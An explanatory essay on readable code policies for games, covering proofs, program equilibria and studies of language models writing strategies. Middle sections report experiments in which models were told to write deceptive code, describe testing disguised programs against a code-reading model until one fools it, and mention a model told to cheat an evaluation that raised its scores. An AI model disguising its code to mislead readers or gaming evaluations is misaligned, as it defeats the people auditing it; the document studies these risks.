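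### Machine-checked proofs for code that a model writes

A language model can write a proof as well as a program. Proof assistants such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Step 4 of the proof about pairs looks like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem call_beats_fold (P c : ℚ) (h : 0 < P) :
    0 < 1 * (P + c) - c := by linarith
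```

According to the theorem, calling has a positive value for any positive rational number P and any rational number c. The `linarith` command makes Lean look for a proof by linear arithmetic.

Lean checks this formula, not the Python program. The theorem does not establish that P is the pot or that the bot's equity is 1. A complete machine-checked proof would also need a formal description of the bot's code and of the rules of Leduc poker. Languages such as Dafny narrow this gap by letting programmers write a claim beside the code it describes, so that a tool can check the code against the claim, though a person still has to decide what to claim.

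### Proving the wrong thing

A proof is only as useful as its specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. AlwaysCall also never folds a pair, because it never folds anything. AlwaysFold is a very weak player, but it folds whenever it faces a bet, so it can't lose more than its ante in any hand. This proves that it loses at most 100 chips over 100 hands, a far lower limit than the 1,300 that a short proof gives for the CSRO bot. One way to catch a specification that is too weak is to check whether deliberately bad programs satisfy it.

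A policy can score well and still have the same problem. Bastani and colleagues trained a network and a tree to balance a pole on a cart, and both got perfect scores. Neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the target position, because the score required only that the pole stay above a certain height. In a related task, where the cart also had to move right, they proved that the pole stays up for ten time steps of a simplified model, which does not rule out a fall at step 11.

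The proof may also concern a different game. In toy Pong, lengthening the paddle removed the failure by making the game easier, so the resulting proof doesn't apply to the original paddle. This matters if the designer can't change the paddle.

Careful reading is a weak safeguard against a wrong specification, as people's mistakes with the capture-the-flag rules showed. The risk grows if a language model writes both the program and its specification, because one misunderstanding can enter both. For example, the CSRO poker prompt describes blinds that the game almost certainly didn't use. A specification based on that prompt could require the bot, when it sits second, to treat the opponent's opening call as if it cost chips, when it is actually free. The published bot would meet this requirement, and a checker could prove that it does.

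## What changes when opponents can read the code?

Readable source code helps both auditors and opponents find a strategy's weaknesses. An auditor can notice that a published poker bot folds too often to late bets and fix it, but an opponent can use the same flaw to win chips throughout a match.

In a zero-sum game, an opponent who reads a strategy's code can gain no more than the strategy's exploitability. Publishing the code of the random rock-paper-scissors player therefore gives an opponent no advantage, as long as the opponent can't obtain its random numbers. If its random number generator starts from a fixed, public seed, an opponent can run a copy and know every move in advance.

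### What CSRO gained from knowing its opponents

Hennes and colleagues tested how much information about opponents helps the language model write strategies. They varied the prompt and accepted the first program the model wrote on each turn. The table shows how the final mixtures did against the 43 rock-paper-scissors bots.

| Information about opponents in the prompt | Average return | Worst loss to a bot |
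|---|---|---|
| None | 135.3 ± 10.2 | 614.2 ± 60.8 |
| Descriptions | 130.2 ± 15.4 | 66.7 ± 25.9 |
| Source code | 166.6 ± 26.1 | 220.9 ± 92.7 |

Programs the model wrote without any information about the opposing bots did as well on average as those it wrote from descriptions of them, but lost badly to at least one bot. Descriptions cut the worst loss by almost 90%. Source code helped less, though the margins of error are wide.

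These figures show that knowing some opponents helps, but they don't show that being readable hurts. The opponents described in the prompt were CSRO's own earlier programs, and the losses were to competition bots that had not read its code. The descriptions probably helped by giving the model something to improve on, since without them every turn began with the same prompt.

Measuring the harm from publishing the code would take a different experiment, in which two groups of attackers try to beat the same finished program, one after reading its code and the other after only playing against it. The harm would be the difference between the two groups' winnings. Hennes and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

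### A program that cooperates with its copy

When both players can gain from cooperating, a player can benefit from having code that its opponent can read. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma with the same scores as before, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Two players who choose their own moves therefore get 1 point each, although both would score 3 by cooperating.

In an open-source game, the players submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. This program, known as CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

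```python
def clique_bot(my_source, opponent_source):
    return "C" if opponent_source == my_source else "D"
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player scores 3. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched scores 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by being the only one to switch. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to work by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998.

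CliqueBot needs its own source code to compare with its opponent's. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes that every program has access to its own source code, but notes that a program could instead reproduce its own code, as programs called quines do.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that if players' fixed moves form an equilibrium, programs that always make those moves form a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect can therefore also be a program equilibrium.

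Cooperation between CliqueBots is also fragile. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a small, irrelevant change, such as an extra comment, is enough to break it. If one player adds `# Cooperate with copies.` to their program, the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player scores 1 instead of 3.

A program could ignore differences in comments by comparing parsed code, because Python drops comments when it parses a program. But Python keeps docstrings and variable names, so changing either would still break the match. Better comparisons can recognise more equivalent programs, but by Rice's theorem none can recognise them all.

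### FairBot looks for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues, presents FairBot, a program that relies on proofs instead of comparing texts. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the opponent always defects, a sound proof system contains no such proof, so FairBot defects and scores 1.

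Two FairBots seem to face a circular problem, because each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

It applies to two FairBots as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
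2. Suppose P is provable. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. The proof system can carry out step 2 itself, because that argument depends only on the two programs. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P.
5. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies of FairBot play each other, each scores 3, and adding a comment to one copy's code changes nothing because the proof is about behaviour. A player who switches to a program that defects scores only 1. A player whose program cooperates in a way FairBot can't prove scores 0, so cooperative programs do better against FairBot when their code is easy to reason about.

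This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because FairBot doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It defects whenever it finds no proof, so it misses some chances to cooperate. A search through all possible proofs might never end. Critch therefore studied programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, and showed that they can still cooperate.

### Simulating the opponent

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a version that runs the opponent's program instead of proving things about it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes it under the name εGroundedFairBot, where ε is a small probability. With ε = 0.1, it works like this:

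1. With probability 0.1, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent's program playing against this one.
3. Make the same move as the simulated opponent.

If two of these programs meet, the simulated opponent may start its own simulation, which may start another. Each program in the chain has a 10% chance of stopping at step 1, so the chain contains ten programs on average and is certain to end. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate.

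The unconditional cooperation in step 1 gives defectors a small profit. A program that always defects scores 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average. If it instead cooperates with probability q, its average score is

1.4 + 2.5q − 0.9q²

The opponent's expected payoff keeps rising until it reaches 3 at q = 1, so an opponent does best by always cooperating. For these payoffs, that is true for any ε up to one third. With a larger ε, an opponent could gain by sometimes defecting.

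The table compares the average scores of the three programs.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | εGroundedFairBot (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A copy with an extra comment | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperates | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The simulation method is harder to use with more players. If each program simulates two opponents with probability 0.9, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow without end.

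None of the three programs needs a person or a language model to understand the opponent's strategy. CliqueBot needs only the exact text of the opponent's code, and εGroundedFairBot needs only a copy it can run, so a file of neural-network weights would work for either. Only FairBot depends on how easy the code is to reason about, and a proof search does that reasoning.

### Language models play open-source games

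People wrote these programs to make theoretical points. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs for open-source games and revise them in response to an opponent's code. The games were the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game.

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a small grid that always contains one red and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for taking either coin, but taking the opponent's colour also deducts 2 points from the opponent. Both players do well if each takes only its own colour.

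Each pairing had 10 independent runs of 10 rewriting rounds. In every round, the model read the opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy in words, and then turned the description into Python. The new programs played each other, and each received the other's current source code as input.

The model had one of three objectives. A score-maximising agent had to get the highest score it could. A cooperative agent had the same goal but had to avoid deceiving or harming its opponent, although it could defend itself. A deceptive agent could mislead its opponent through the logic or presentation of its code when that helped it.

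Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner plot the average payoffs but don't give the exact numbers. All three types of agent generally scored highest against cooperative agents. Score-maximising and deceptive agents took only moderate advantage of cooperative ones. Score-maximising agents did best in the Coin Game, while results in the prisoner's dilemma varied by pairing. Deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents in either game.

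This is encouraging, but the experiment was a weak test of deception. The prompt for writing the Python program prohibited comments, which ruled out one of the easiest ways to mislead a reader. Most of the planned deception is also missing from a Coin Game program that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print. The plan called for a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and for comments that concealed a one-step look-ahead. The finished program has neither, and its look-ahead is easy to see.

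The same program has two faults that the paper doesn't mention. Its plan assumes that the opponent usually heads for the red coin, but the code passes the two coins to the prediction function in the wrong order. On a three-by-three grid, the program therefore almost always predicts that the opponent will go for the blue coin. The program also values taking the opponent's coin at 2, although this changes the score difference by 3. Deceptive agents may have gained little partly because their programs didn't work as planned.

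GPT-4o, another language model, classified the strategies. In its classification, deceptive agents most often tried to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. But GPT-4o was given each agent's private description as well as its code, so it may have counted feints that were described but never coded.

Programs that analysed the opponent's code during play were most common in the first round, and the agents wrote far fewer of them after that. GPT-4o still classified only 9.9% of later strategies as independent of the opponent's previous strategy and code. Most of the adaptation therefore happened when the model rewrote its program. In the prisoner's dilemma the programs became simpler, often variants of tit-for-tat, while in the Coin Game they mostly became more complex.

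### Would cooperative agents survive?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. If xᵢ is the share of type i, its rate of change is

xᵢ × (average payoff of type i − average payoff of the population)

In the Coin Game, score-maximising agents eventually replaced the other two types. The prisoner's dilemma had more than one stable outcome, including a population of only cooperative agents and one of only deceptive agents.

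The paper calls these outcomes approximate program equilibria, which is generous because the simulation compares only three sets of instructions. A program equilibrium requires that no possible program would do better, and nobody searched for a better one.

In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar but not necessarily identical code. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

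However, the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat if the code analysis was inconclusive, so programs that ignored their opponent's code could have produced the same result. Matches against defecting programs with similar text would show whether the analysis helped.

### Responding to a partner's code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that code lets one agent respond directly to another's policy, which is impractical when the policy is a vector of millions of weights. In their method, o4-mini reads the other agent's program and writes a response. The response is run through tests and trial games, and written feedback on the results guides the next revision. Once the response is finished, the two agents swap roles. The final programs don't read each other during play.

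Lin and colleagues first tested three games in which two agents choose simultaneously from three actions and receive the same payoff. The agents reached the best joint outcome in all three, within one update. In one of them, the Climbing Game, the payoffs are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Action 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Responding to the other agent's code doesn't always lead to the best outcome in this game. Suppose the column agent's program plays action 3. The row agent's best response is also action 3, for 5 points. The column agent then switches to action 2 for 6, and the row agent follows for 7. Neither can gain by changing alone, so they stay at 7 instead of reaching 11. The agents in the experiment reached 11 immediately, so the model may have just picked the largest number in the table. Lin and colleagues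 don't report results for a model that can't see its partner's code.

The method was unstable in a harder task, where two agents on a grid have to collect food together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average score varied widely and fell in later updates. The method returns the best pair of programs it finds, which in this task came from the 16th update.

The agents share a goal in all these tasks. Lin and colleagues justify full access to code partly by arguing that fully cooperative agents have no incentive to deceive each other. Their results therefore can't show how well the method would work with rivals.

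### CodeClash and the value of looking

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), language models competed by developing whole codebases. In each round, a model could take up to 30 steps to edit its files before its program played the opponent's. Between rounds, the model kept only what it had stored in its files, but it received detailed match records. Eight models competed in six games, including poker and simulated tank combat. Every pair played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in each game, 1,680 tournaments in total.

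The models normally couldn't see each other's code. In a separate test with three models, each received its opponent's code from the previous round.

| Model | Rounds won with code visible | Change from hidden code | Rounds in which it looked at the opponent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | +7.8 points | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | −1.8 points | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | −5.5 points | 52.9% |

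Reading opponents' code more often didn't reliably help, since the model that read it least gained the most. The changes may also be due to chance, because each model played only 20 tournaments in this test and wins tend to cluster within a tournament. If one model usually wins nearly every round of a tournament, the standard error for GPT-5 could be as high as 10 points.

According to the main text, this test used Core War, a contest between small programs in shared memory, but according to an appendix it used Halite, a strategy game. Halite seems more likely because Yang and colleagues write that visible code did not change the models' ranking, and GPT-5 ranks first among these three in Halite but well behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Core War.

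Reading an opponent's code helps only if the model can use what it finds to write a better program. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether match records or tests supported each model's edits. By this measure, every model outside the Claude family made unsupported edits in more than 65% of rounds. Most models also rarely checked whether an edit helped. Newer models may make better use of an opponent's code.

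The codebases became harder to read during a tournament. The number of files grew almost steadily, and models never reused most of the new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament, 18 of which it used only in the round it made them, while o3 created fewer than five. Some file names, such as `analyze_round_13_v2.py`, show how versions accumulated.

Yang and colleagues also compared the programs each model wrote for BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid, across ten tournaments against the same opponent. The programs' text became less similar with every round, so someone who had studied one program would have had more new code to read in the next. The comparison used only text, so it doesn't show how much the strategies differed.

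### When it pays to be misread

A player in a zero-sum game has no reason to help an opponent understand its code. Yang and colleagues expect the best players in CodeClash to adapt to their opponents while remaining "indecipherable in their own play". The code's owner would ideally want an auditor to understand it and a rival to misread it, but both may be reading the same file with the same language model, which would make this difficult.

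In the prisoner's dilemma, the incentive depends on how accurate the reader is. Suppose the reader cooperates if it believes that the opponent's program will cooperate, and defects otherwise. It recognises a cooperative program with probability h and mistakes a defecting program for a cooperative one with probability m. The average scores against this reader are:

cooperative program = 3h

defecting program = 5m + (1 − m) = 1 + 4m

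The best model on SPARC was right about 88% of the time. If it were equally accurate on both kinds of program, h would be 0.88 and m would be 0.12. Cooperating would then earn 2.64 and defecting 1.48. With h still at 0.88, defecting would earn more only if m exceeded 0.41.

But SPARC's programs were not written to fool anyone. A player with access to the language model that will read its program can test disguised programs on that model before submitting one. If each disguise has an independent 12% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. If the model makes the same mistake in the real game, the player scores 5.

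Deceptive code can arise without anyone intending it, because a search that selects programs by their scores against code-reading opponents will favour any program that those opponents misread. In CSRO, for example, a program whose false docstring misled the language model would face weaker responses and might keep more weight in the equilibrium. Hennes and colleagues don't test for this effect.

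If a player runs its opponent's program, as εGroundedFairBot does, the opponent gains nothing from false names and comments, because they don't change the simulated move. This works well when the game is a single move. In a longer game, a simulation shows only what the program does in the situations that arise in that run.

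## What stays hidden when the code is in plain view?

A reader may be unable to predict how a strategy will play even if every line is correct, the comments are accurate and nobody has tried to disguise anything. The program may have learned from the match so far, rely on a component nobody can read, or be too long to hold in mind. Even a short, clear program can have surprising results when many players run it at once.

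### What a program learns during a match

The CSRO rock-paper-scissors program never changes its own code, but its play depends on tables that it fills in during the match. Suppose two copies have each played 500 rounds, one against an opponent who always plays rock and the other against an opponent who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order. Both opponents have just played rock. The first copy predicts another rock and plays paper, while the second predicts paper and plays scissors. A reader therefore can't work out from the code alone what the program will play after a rock.

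The relative weight of the program's 32 experts also shifts quickly. Each expert's vote is the fifth power of its score, which shrinks by 1.5% every round and gains 1 after a correct guess. If expert A has a score of 10 and expert B a score of 8 early in a match, and only B is right in the next two rounds, B's vote goes from about a third of A's to slightly more than A's.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Vote of A | Vote of B |
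|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 8 | 100,000 | 32,768 |
| One round later | 9.85 | 8.88 | 92,722 | 55,216 |
| Two rounds later | 9.70 | 9.75 | 85,973 | 87,965 |

The source code shows how the experts' scores change, but not what they are at a given moment. At first, A can outvote three experts that each have B's score, but not four. Two rounds later, B alone outvotes A.

The program's tables of past sequences also keep growing. If both players move irregularly, the tables hold more than 4,000 counts after 500 rounds. The source resembles the training procedure of a neural network, which is also readable code that fills in numbers from experience.

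Hennes and colleagues call this kind of adaptation transparent, and the best argument for their view is that the numbers in the tables have labels. Anyone can print the tables in the middle of a match and look up how often the opponent followed two rocks with paper. The networks they trained for comparison also have a memory that changes during a match, but its entries have no such meaning. A reader can also rebuild all the program's counts from a record of the moves. Rebuilding the scores would also require the random seed or a log, because the experts break ties at random. All this is more useful to someone who investigates a match afterwards than to someone who has to approve the program beforehand, when the tables are still empty.

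### Components that nobody can read

A clear rule can depend on something that isn't clear, as in this policy for a tank game:

```python
def policy(screen):
    enemies = detector.find(screen, "tank")
    return "retreat" if len(enemies) >= 3 else "advance"
```

If the detector is a neural network, a reader can be sure that the policy retreats when the detector finds three tanks, but can't tell whether it will count a tank half hidden by smoke. *Code as Policies* (2022) describes robot programs with a similar division. A language model turns a written command into code, and the code processes the output of object detectors and calls ready-made movement functions. A game policy could go further and call a language model to choose every move. Its source might then be a single readable line, with the whole strategy inside the language model.

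Numbers can be opaque too, even when their role is obvious. If the opponent raises in the first round, the CSRO poker bot multiplies the weight of a Jack by 0.1, a Queen by 0.7 and a King by 2. A King therefore becomes nearly three times as likely as a Queen. A comment in the code calls these numbers heuristics that still need tuning. Whether they are right depends on the opponent, so reading the code can't settle it. The equilibrium strategy discussed earlier opens with a raise about equally often with a Queen and with a King, so its opening raise is almost no evidence of which of the two cards it has.

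An expert could check a handful of numbers like these one at a time, but not thousands of them.

Code is useful here because it separates the opaque component from the rest of the strategy. In the tank game, testers can check the retreat rule by itself by replacing the detector with a stand-in that reports any number of tanks they choose. They can separately measure how often the real detector miscounts. A network that goes straight from the screen to a move has no obvious place to divide it for this kind of testing.

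Researchers can also keep some opaque components out. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write game policies and automatically rejected any program that tried to open a file or use the network. Accepted programs therefore can't load a neural network from disk or consult a language model online, but they can still contain a long list of constants.

### Too much to keep in mind

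Each expert in the rock-paper-scissors program is only a few lines long, and a programmer can understand most of them in a minute. Predicting the program's move is much harder because every expert can vote. To work out round 501 by hand, a reader would have to update 32 scores 500 times, which takes 16,000 multiplications, before counting any votes for that round.

The number of relationships between a program's parts grows faster than the number of parts. A reader can see that `meta_imitation` is redundant only by comparing it with other experts, and 32 experts form 496 pairs. Such comparisons become harder in a codebase that keeps gaining files, as many did in CodeClash.

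Language models may have similar trouble. When CSRO's model had only one attempt at each program, it did worse overall after reading its opponents' full source code than after reading descriptions. Hennes and colleagues suggest that a large amount of source code is harder to use in a single pass. Twenty programs as long as the published one would total about 6,800 lines. But the results were noisy, and the model did better with the full source when it could revise its programs.

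A reader with a specific question rarely needs to read the whole program. To prove that the poker bot never folds a pair, a reader can ignore all its counts of the opponent's folds. Tools called program slicers can find the lines that might affect a chosen result, and would remove most of the useless bookkeeping from that bot. They would help much less with the rock-paper-scissors program, because nearly every line can affect the next move. The remaining option for a program like that is to make it smaller, for example with a depth limit, though it may then play less well.

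### Ten players running the same code

A program can be short enough to understand completely and still produce unexpected results when several agents run it. Gallego studied this in two games, each with ten agents that all ran the same Python function for 1,000 steps.

In Cleanup, the agents move around a grid with a river and an orchard. An apple is worth 1 point, but apples grow back only if the river is clean enough. An agent loses 1 point when it fires a beam that removes waste, while everyone benefits. Gathering has apples but no river. In both games, agents can also fire at rivals to put them out of action for 25 steps.

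A language model wrote the function and revised it three times, with instructions to maximise the average reward per agent. In one version of the experiment, it received only its previous code and that average. In the other, it also received four social measures:

- efficiency, the total reward of all the agents divided by the number of steps
- equality, which is 1 if every agent earns the same
- sustainability, which is higher if agents still collect rewards late in the game
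- peace, the average number of agents that rivals have not put out of action

The table shows average efficiency.

| Game | Model | First draft | Revised with reward only | Revised with social measures too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

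For Gemini in Cleanup, the richer feedback raised the average from 179 to 275 points per agent. But each version had only three independent runs, and the two versions' ranges overlap (1.16 to 2.57 with reward only, 1.44 to 3.49 with the social measures).

Gallego's explanation is that a low reward in Cleanup can have opposite causes. With too few cleaners, waste builds up and the apples stop growing. With too many, the agents lose more reward by cleaning than they gain from the extra apples. The average reward can be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model's program needs more cleaners or fewer. The social measures distinguish the two cases, because too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality.

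Gallego then looked for this difference in the code. In the printed program from the reward-only version, only four of the ten agents clean, and each starts when waste reaches its own fixed level (15%, 20%, 40% or 45%). The program written with richer feedback sends more cleaners as waste increases and moves them to positions where the beam removes the most waste.

This is a good use of readable code, since the scores alone would not have suggested either difference. But the two programs differ in both the number of cleaners and where they stand, and Gallego doesn't report a test that changes only one of these. The Gathering results are a reason for caution. The printed reward-only program for that game has several rules for attacking rivals, which Gallego considers a waste of actions, yet the two kinds of feedback led to almost the same efficiency. Perhaps agents that collect apples in separate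 strips of the map seldom meet, or perhaps the printed program isn't typical.

High scores on social measures do not prove good conduct. In a separate test, a model told to cheat the evaluation raised both its reward and its scores on those measures.

### Fair rules and unequal rewards

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, went on to have a coding agent rewrite the prompts, feedback and helper functions used by the model that writes the policies. The coding agent's goal was to maximise either efficiency or the reward of the worst-off agent. In Cleanup, the best Gemini programs for these two goals assign the cleaning roughly like this:

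```python
# Goal: efficiency. The lowest-numbered agents always clean.
is_cleaner = agent_id < team_size

# Goal: worst-off agent. The roles rotate every 50 steps.
role = (agent_id + step // 50) % 10
is_cleaner = role in (1, 4, 8)
```

In the first program, the cleaning team grows from two agents to ten as the river gets dirtier, so agents 0 and 1 always have to clean. In the second, each agent is on duty for 300 of the 1,000 steps. All ten agents run the same file in both cases, but each agent's job depends on its number.

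| | Fixed cleaners | Rotating cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 3.25 | 3.19 |
| Equality | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Reward of the worst-off agent | −182 | 296 |

A careful reader of the first program could predict that agents 0 and 1 will do badly, but couldn't easily calculate the −182 from the code. The figure depends on how fast waste builds up, how fast apples grow back and what the other nine agents do.

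Two rules that each look fair can have an unequal effect together that is hard to see by reading them separately. One program by Claude Sonnet 4.6 rotates cleaning duty every 50 steps and moves each agent to a new apple zone every 200. Apart from an emergency rule for a very dirty river, every agent cleans for 200 steps and has each of the five zones once. But when the two rotations are combined, agent 0 spends half of its time in zones 0 and 2 on cleaning duty, while agent 2 spends half of its time in zones 1 and 4 on it. If some zones have more apples than others, the agents therefore give up different numbers of apples to clean. The program's equality score was 0.83, but nobody has tested whether this overlap is the reason.

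Gallego points out that these games are no longer true social dilemmas when one function controls every player, since no agent can choose to leave the cleaning to others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies groups whose players run different programs. Three language models wrote 9,216 strategies for three games, with instructions to be selfish for half of the strategies and to serve the group for the other half.

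In one of the games, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game doubles every contribution and divides it equally among all n players, so a contributor gets back 2/n points from their own contribution, which is 0.50 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. Everyone scores 2 per round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

Willis and colleagues simulated a population of 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of more successful users. With larger groups, the population ended up mostly selfish and total rewards were low. The change was in the mix of programs in use, which nobody could discover by reading a single program.

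Defenders of code policies can answer that code lets researchers run such group experiments with little compute, since a finished program needs no further calls to a language model. This let Willis and colleagues run groups of up to 256. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had already named checking behaviour in advance as a main advantage of writing strategies as algorithms. Willis and colleagues also tested each program against every possible history in a seven-round game with three opponents. A player learns only how many others cooperated, so each round has four possibilities, and there are 4⁰ + 4¹ + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 histories.

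Such a test describes one program thoroughly, but separate simulations were still needed to find out how a large group behaves. Developers could read each strategy before using it, as Willis and colleagues suggest, but at five minutes each, 9,216 programs would take 768 hours. Small neural policies also take little compute to simulate, but readable code gives developers a chance to find the rule behind a bad result and replace it, for example with one that rotates the cleaners.

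### Why the author wrote it

Code shows what a policy does, but not why its author wrote it. The CSRO poker bot folds too often to late bets. Someone who wanted to win but underestimated how often people bluff could have written that rule, and someone who wanted the opponent to win could have written the same one.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. Different combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it can produce the same policy, and neither watching the policy in more situations nor choosing the simplest explanation is enough to identify the right combination. That requires assumptions about what the agent ought to want or how it ought to reason. The result concerns behaviour, and source code can contain further clues, such as names and comments, but an author with something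 to hide can make these misleading.

In Gallego's second study, the goal of every run is known, so we can compare it with the results. In Cleanup, the strategies clearly differed by goal. All four runs that aimed to help the worst-off agent produced an explicit way to share the cleaning, and none of the four that aimed for efficiency did. In Gathering, equality was above 0.94 in all four runs, even though their only goal was efficiency. Dividing the map into territories avoids wasted effort and happens to give everyone a similar share. A reader who inferred from the equal rewards that fairness was a goal would be wrong.

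Results can even mislead readers about a run's goal. In Cleanup with Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model, the run that aimed for efficiency reached an efficiency of 0.87, while the run that aimed to help the worst-off agent reached 1.71. There was only one run for each goal, so the difference may have been luck.

An auditor who wants to know a program's purpose can also examine records of how it was written. Gallego's coding agent worked in a git repository, which stores every change to the files, and a log recorded how each change affected the score. These records and the prompts show what the researcher asked for and how the code developed, but not everything that led the model to write it that way.

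The author's purpose may not matter much for a finished program, because an intention that didn't affect the code can't affect what the program does. The purpose matters more when the same author will write the next version.
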